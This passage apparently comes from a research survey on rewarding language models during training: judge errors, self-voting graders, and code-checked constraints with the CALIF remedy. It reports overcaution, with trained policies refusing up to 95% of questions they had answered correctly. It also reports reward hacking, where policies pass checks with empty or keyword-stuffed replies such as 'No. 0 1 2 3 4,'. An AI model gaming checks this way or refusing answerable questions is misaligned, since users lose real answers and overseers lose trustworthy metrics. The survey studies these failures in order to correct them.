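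After training with the judges, Llama refused questions about countries as well as capitals. It refused 83% of the "In what country is X?" questions that it had almost always answered correctly, compared with 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. On other kinds of question, such as those about a person's occupation, policies trained with the judges refused less often than policies trained with random rejections.

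Before training, a developer can count, for each kind of question, how often the judge rejects answers that the untrained policy gives consistently. This count is only a rough guide to later refusals. For Llama, its rank correlation with them was 0.65 at the 35% threshold but only 0.14 at the key-matched threshold. The result also depends on how the questions are grouped. The judges rejected only 18% of the consistent, correct answers about capitals overall, because most of the questions were about familiar countries, and this average hid the higher rejection rate for former states.

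### A vote of five judges

A majority vote can remove an error that only one judge makes, but these judges tended to reject the same correct answers. On PopQA, when one judge rejected a correct answer at the 35% threshold, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A vote of five judges, with thresholds set so that the vote accepted 35% of answers, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. Policies trained on the vote's verdicts refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions in this category.

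The vote was nevertheless better than its individual judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. With looser thresholds, it rejected only two to four of the twelve while accepting no more wrong answers than individual judges did at their 50% threshold. A looser vote might therefore help in training, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with one.

Two evaluations that involved no training suggest that judges often share errors. Both convert the average correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges, using the same formula as the earlier calculation for overlapping criteria. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven families, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been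 independent, their unanimous verdicts would almost always have been right.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten smaller judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

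*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one, but accuracy on school mathematics still fell late in training while the reward rose. By contrast, training with Liu and colleagues' pairs of judges improved a policy on medical questions.

### The policy's own vote as the grader

For their last grader, Yue and Vance built the answer key from the policy's own answers, without using a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the policy before training it. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

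Policies trained with this vote scored 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key across six combinations of policy and question collection (95% interval −1.1 to +0.7). The vote-trained policies refused to answer questions about 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the capitals of former states that they had known. Policies trained with Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than the vote-trained policies, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 3.1 points higher, so better information still helped somewhat.

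None of the 18 runs rewarded by the vote ended with the model refusing every question, but four of the six runs rewarded by the answer key with the Qwen policy on NQ-open did. There, scoring against the key marked 37–39% of correct answers wrong because their wording didn't match, and these errors occurred on all kinds of question. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse in Llama-3.1-8B, which is irreversible because all responses in a group made up entirely of refusals get the same reward.

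The vote failed where the policy was confidently wrong. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the vote scored 3.4 points below the answer key, because answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were right only 47% of the time. Requiring 27 matching samples removed the gap, but a developer needs some labelled questions to find the right threshold.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) compared two ways of choosing among one model's twelve answers to each olympiad mathematics problem. The most common answer was right 65.4% of the time, while the answer favoured by a panel of models that solved the problem separately was right 72.6% of the time. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), training a policy on agreement among its own answers concentrates it on its initial majority answer, and if that answer is wrong, the correct one can disappear from its samples.

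Wilson and colleagues found that votes and correct labels gave updates in nearly the same direction on mathematics, because the votes' errors were specific to single problems. But over 20 training steps, the share of MATH-500 problems on which the majority answer was right rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with correct labels and only to 77.2% with votes. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, so it has no obvious equivalent for most open-ended instructions.

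### What this may mean for ambiguous criteria

An ambiguous criterion may produce the same pattern when the judge's interpretation depends on the kind of prompt. For example, the judge described earlier interprets "brief" as under 50 words whenever a prompt mentions a phone. Unlike a limit picked at random, this one depends on a feature the policy can recognise, so the policy could learn to write very short replies to all such prompts, including new ones. A few training prompts might be enough to teach it this, and the average score might hardly change. The policy would generalise an interpretation the developer wanted in the same way.

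This is an inference from factual recall, where each question had a known answer and "I don't know" earned the same reward on every question. A policy that writes apologies usually has no reply with a guaranteed reward, so a strict judge might change how it writes instead of making it refuse.

The closest evidence on style comes from an experiment on length, in which a grader accepted wrong answers of five words or more. The policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, and about 67% of the effect carried over. Yue and Vance also considered a task with open-ended requests, some of them harmful, but trained no policy on it because the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster in particular categories. No one has tested whether a judge's consistent misreading of a style or constraint criterion spreads in the same way.

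## Constraints checked by code instead of a judge

A developer can avoid a judge's errors by training only on constraints that a program can check, such as word limits, required phrases and formats. But a response can meet all these constraints without answering the request, and experiments show that policies learn to write such responses.

### From a constraint to a reward

Suppose a prompt asks for an apology for a late parcel in under 80 words, with the word "refund" at least twice. One short program counts the words and another counts the uses of "refund". Each returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A simple reward, $r_{\text{ver}}$, is the share of constraints met, like the fractional reward for checklists. A 60-word apology that uses "refund" once earns 0.5, while the reply "Refund, refund." earns 1 because neither program checks whether the reply apologizes.

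These checks began as a benchmark, IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) because human evaluation was slow and expensive and LLM judges could be biased. It has about 500 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as "write in more than 400 words". *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, used checks of this kind as a reward, alongside mathematics problems with known answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose only from 81.1 to 82.4 during that stage.

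Even a word limit can be read in more than one way. If a reply begins "Here is your apology:", that line may or may not count toward an 80-word limit. IFEval therefore reports a strict score and a loose one, which allows for an extra first or last line and some formatting. A program used for training applies the same reading every time, so any mistake it makes is systematic. *Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such programs with human experts. When the programs passed a response, the experts agreed 96% of the time, but the programs rejected only 81% of the responses that the experts rejected.

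### Constraints the policy has not seen

By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 types of constraint and little else. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

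The researchers then used GRPO to train policies on IFEval's constraints and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. This training raised the IFEval score of the Tülu 3 8B model, taken from before its own reinforcement learning, from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, so some of what the policy learned carried over to new constraints.

Policies did better when training prompts combined up to five or six constraints, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. They also did better when the range of numerical limits in training included the test range than when the two ranges did not overlap (for example, 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test).

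Pyatkin and colleagues also trained policies with DPO, using the same prompts and checks. GRPO scored ten points higher than DPO on IFEval (89.7 against 79.7) but only about one point higher on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3), so its advantage in this comparison was mostly on familiar kinds of constraint.

### Meeting the constraint without answering

The trained Tülu policy became worse at ordinary requests, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt asked what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit and required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted passages. The policy kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem.

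Some loss of quality is unavoidable. A one-sentence summary whose words must start with successive letters of the alphabet will probably be worse than an unconstrained one. But a correct answer to the flower shop question could have met all the constraints.

To correct this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scores how well a response answers the whole prompt. If $V$ is the reward from the programs and $S$ is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

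$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7,\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, so most of the gain on new constraints disappeared. The reward still favours compliance over a useful answer. If a prompt has one constraint worth 1 point, an empty reply that meets it earns 0.5, while a good answer that breaks it earns 0.

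*IFDECORATOR* (2025) instead adds a check that the response fulfils the instruction's intent. Both remedies again require a model to assess quality.

### What the checker's reward leaves out

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in current models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request without constraints, three LLM judges gave its explanation an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality. Models that met more of IFBench's constraints tended to answer the requests less well. The testing company Artificial Analysis nevertheless uses only IFBench's constraint score to rate instruction following.

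The same trade-off appears in OLMo 3, a family of open models. In all three pairs the researchers compared, the model met more constraints after training with verifiable rewards but gave worse answers than before. The training also covered other tasks, so the constraint checks may not be the only cause.

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward omits. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and response $y$,

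$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x).$$

The first term on the right concerns whether the response meets the constraints, which a program can check. The second term is how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone, which the program does not measure. The last term is the same for every response.

The researchers can estimate the second term without a judge because a language model assigns a probability to every token. They give the starting policy only the request and calculate $\ell(y)$, the average log-probability per token that it assigns to a response $y$. A reply such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4," should have a low $\ell$ because few people would answer a request for an explanation that way.

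But a high value does not guarantee a good answer. When the researchers added a bonus that grew with $\ell$, Qwen3-1.7B learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

### How CALIF computes its reward

The researchers' method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a response for falling within a range of $\ell$ instead of for having the highest value. Before training, the starting policy writes one response to the request with its constraints and one without them. The average log-probabilities of these two responses, both calculated from the request alone, are the lower limit $\ell_0$ and the upper limit $\ell_1$. The reward is then

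$$r=\begin{cases}r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0,\\ r_{\text{ver}}+\alpha\,\mathbf 1[r_{\text{ver}}>0] & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1,\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1,\end{cases}$$

with a bonus $\alpha$ of 0.1 in the main experiments. If $\ell_0$ happens to be above $\ell_1$, there is no bonus, and the reward is still zero above $\ell_1$.

Suppose the only constraint on an apology is a maximum of 80 words, and the limits are $\ell_0=-1.5$ and $\ell_1=-1.1$. These values of $\ell$ are invented.

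| Reply | Program's reward | $\ell$ | CALIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry." | 1 | −4.0 | 1 |
| A full apology in 60 words | 1 | −1.3 | 1.1 |
| "We are sorry" ten times | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A full apology in 120 words | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |

The program alone can't distinguish the first three replies. With CALIF, GRPO gives the four replies advantages of +0.90, +1.09, −1.00 and −1.00, so training still encourages "Sorry." almost as much as the full apology. The bonus matters more once every reply passes the check. If two replies earn 1 and two earn 1.1, dividing by the standard deviation turns the small difference into advantages of −1 and +1. This may be why CALIF preserved quality at every value of $\alpha$ the researchers tried, from 0.001 to 1.

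### What CALIF gained and gave up

Yoon and colleagues trained five policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints. The table gives the averages on IFBench. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of each response from 1 to 10 by how well it answered the request without its constraints.

| Training | Constraint score | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
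| Program's reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept 43% of the improvement in the constraint score and avoided the loss of quality. With the program's reward alone, many of the additional answers that passed the check were poor. On prompts where a policy failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points with the program's reward alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. For example, when asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, the policy trained on the program's reward alone answered "config".

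A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not solve the problem. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve quality, Qwen3-1.7B's constraint score rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 6.6 points for CALIF.

Training on the program's reward alone also hurt performance on constraints that no program had checked. On three benchmarks graded with rubrics, the resulting policies beat the untrained ones in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while policies trained with CALIF did so in 40. For example, Qwen3-1.7B's pass rate on AdvancedIF's complex single messages was 18.1% before training, 12.4% after training on the program's reward and 19.3% after CALIF. The researchers evaluated each policy three times but don't report repeated training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

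### A judge's bonus instead

The researchers also tried an LLM judge in place of the likelihood range. The reward was

$$r_{\text{judge}}=r_{\text{ver}}+\alpha\,\mathbf 1[r_{\text{ver}}>0\ \text{and}\ s_{\text{judge}}>\tau],$$

where $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's rating of the response and the threshold $\tau$ is that judge's average rating on the training prompts. The judge was either the untrained policy itself or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

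| Policy | Source of the bonus | IFBench constraint score | Response quality | AdvancedIF pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 | 32.9 |
| | Untrained policy as judge | 28.1 | 4.64 | 30.2 |
| | Larger judge | 26.9 | 5.43 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | CALIF | 43.3 | 4.95 | 46.2 |
| | Untrained policy as judge | 39.3 | 5.23 | 44.2 |
| | Larger judge | 41.0 | 5.32 | 46.9 |

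CALIF beat both judges on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 8B and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B, though some margins were very small. Training with the judges generally produced higher response quality, which is expected because the training judges and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same rating prompt.

This comparison tests a narrow use of a judge. The judge could only add a fixed bonus to a response that had already met at least one constraint. CALIF gives zero reward to overly predictable text, and the judge's reward had no equivalent rule. CALIF also assumes that the starting policy already answers the request well. It can discourage an empty apology, for example, but it can't directly reward warmth.

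### Code, judge or both

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared the three kinds of reward most directly in *VerIF*. They trained a Tülu 3 model on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Programs could check length, format and keywords, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B judged the other constraints, about 78% of the total. Half of the mixed reward depended on passing all the programs' checks, and half on the judge accepting all the other constraints.

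| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Programs and judge, each for its own constraints | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Judge, only for constraints that programs can't check | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |

Multi-IF tests the same kind of constraint as IFEval in longer conversations, and CFBench includes constraints on style and content that need a judge. Training with programs alone gave the lowest scores of the four rewards on all three benchmarks, even though programs grade IFEval and Multi-IF. On CFBench, the policy scored lower than before training. The mixed reward also depended on a capable judge. Its IFEval score fell from 84.5 to 76.9 when the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which does not reason before answering, instead of QwQ-32B.

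Zeng and colleagues used the same collection of instructions and got a better result for code checks. Averaged over five benchmarks, each of four policies scored 0.8 to 2.7 points higher when trained only on code-checkable constraints than when trained only on judged ones. They also report that code-only training beat mixed training, but in their averages each method was ahead for two of the four policies, by at most 0.6 points. Three of the five benchmarks contain only code-checkable constraints. On CFBench, mixed training did as well as or better than code-only training for all four policies.

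In the code-only run of Peng and colleagues, the instructions still contained constraints on style and content, but the policy got no reward for meeting them, so it could learn to ignore them. Zeng and colleagues trained their code-only policies on instructions without such constraints. This difference may explain why code-only training did so much better in their experiment, although the starting models and judges also differed.

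They trained their best policies with some judged constraints, but at most one per instruction, because the judge missed more violations when an instruction had several. They also removed instructions on which a policy never received a reward in a trial run. Together, the two changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 57.3 with ordinary mixed training to 64.8, and cut the time per training step by 58% for the 32-billion-parameter policy.

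Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) also improved results by adding code checks to a judge, in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. Their basic reward combined a rubric with an overall score, both from the same judge. With the same training prompts, adding code checks raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's score from 65.7 to 69.2 on IFEval, from 19.3 to 21.3 on IFBench, and from 58.4 to 59.3 on WritingBench, which tests writing quality. They did not train a policy with code checks alone.

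When code can check every constraint, using a judge instead may lower scores only slightly. When Dash and colleagues gave their judges the true list of constraints, the trained policies scored 1.3 points (smaller judge) and 0.6 points (larger judge) lower on IFEval than a policy trained with programs checking the constraints. Errors in the checklists written by DeepSeek-R1 lowered scores more, by 2.6 to 3.5 points.

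The evidence favours checking constraints with code where possible and using a judge for the rest. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) improves GRPO for code-checked constraints but acknowledges that subjective or underspecified ones would probably still require a learned reward and bring back judge bias.

*Instructions are all you need* (2025) tries to avoid a judge for these constraints too. A model answers an instruction twice, once with a constraint such as "be warm" and once without it. The researchers label the first answer as meeting the constraint and the second as failing it, then train a small reward model on these labels. Some labels will be wrong, since a model may write a warm answer without being asked or a cold one when asked for warmth.
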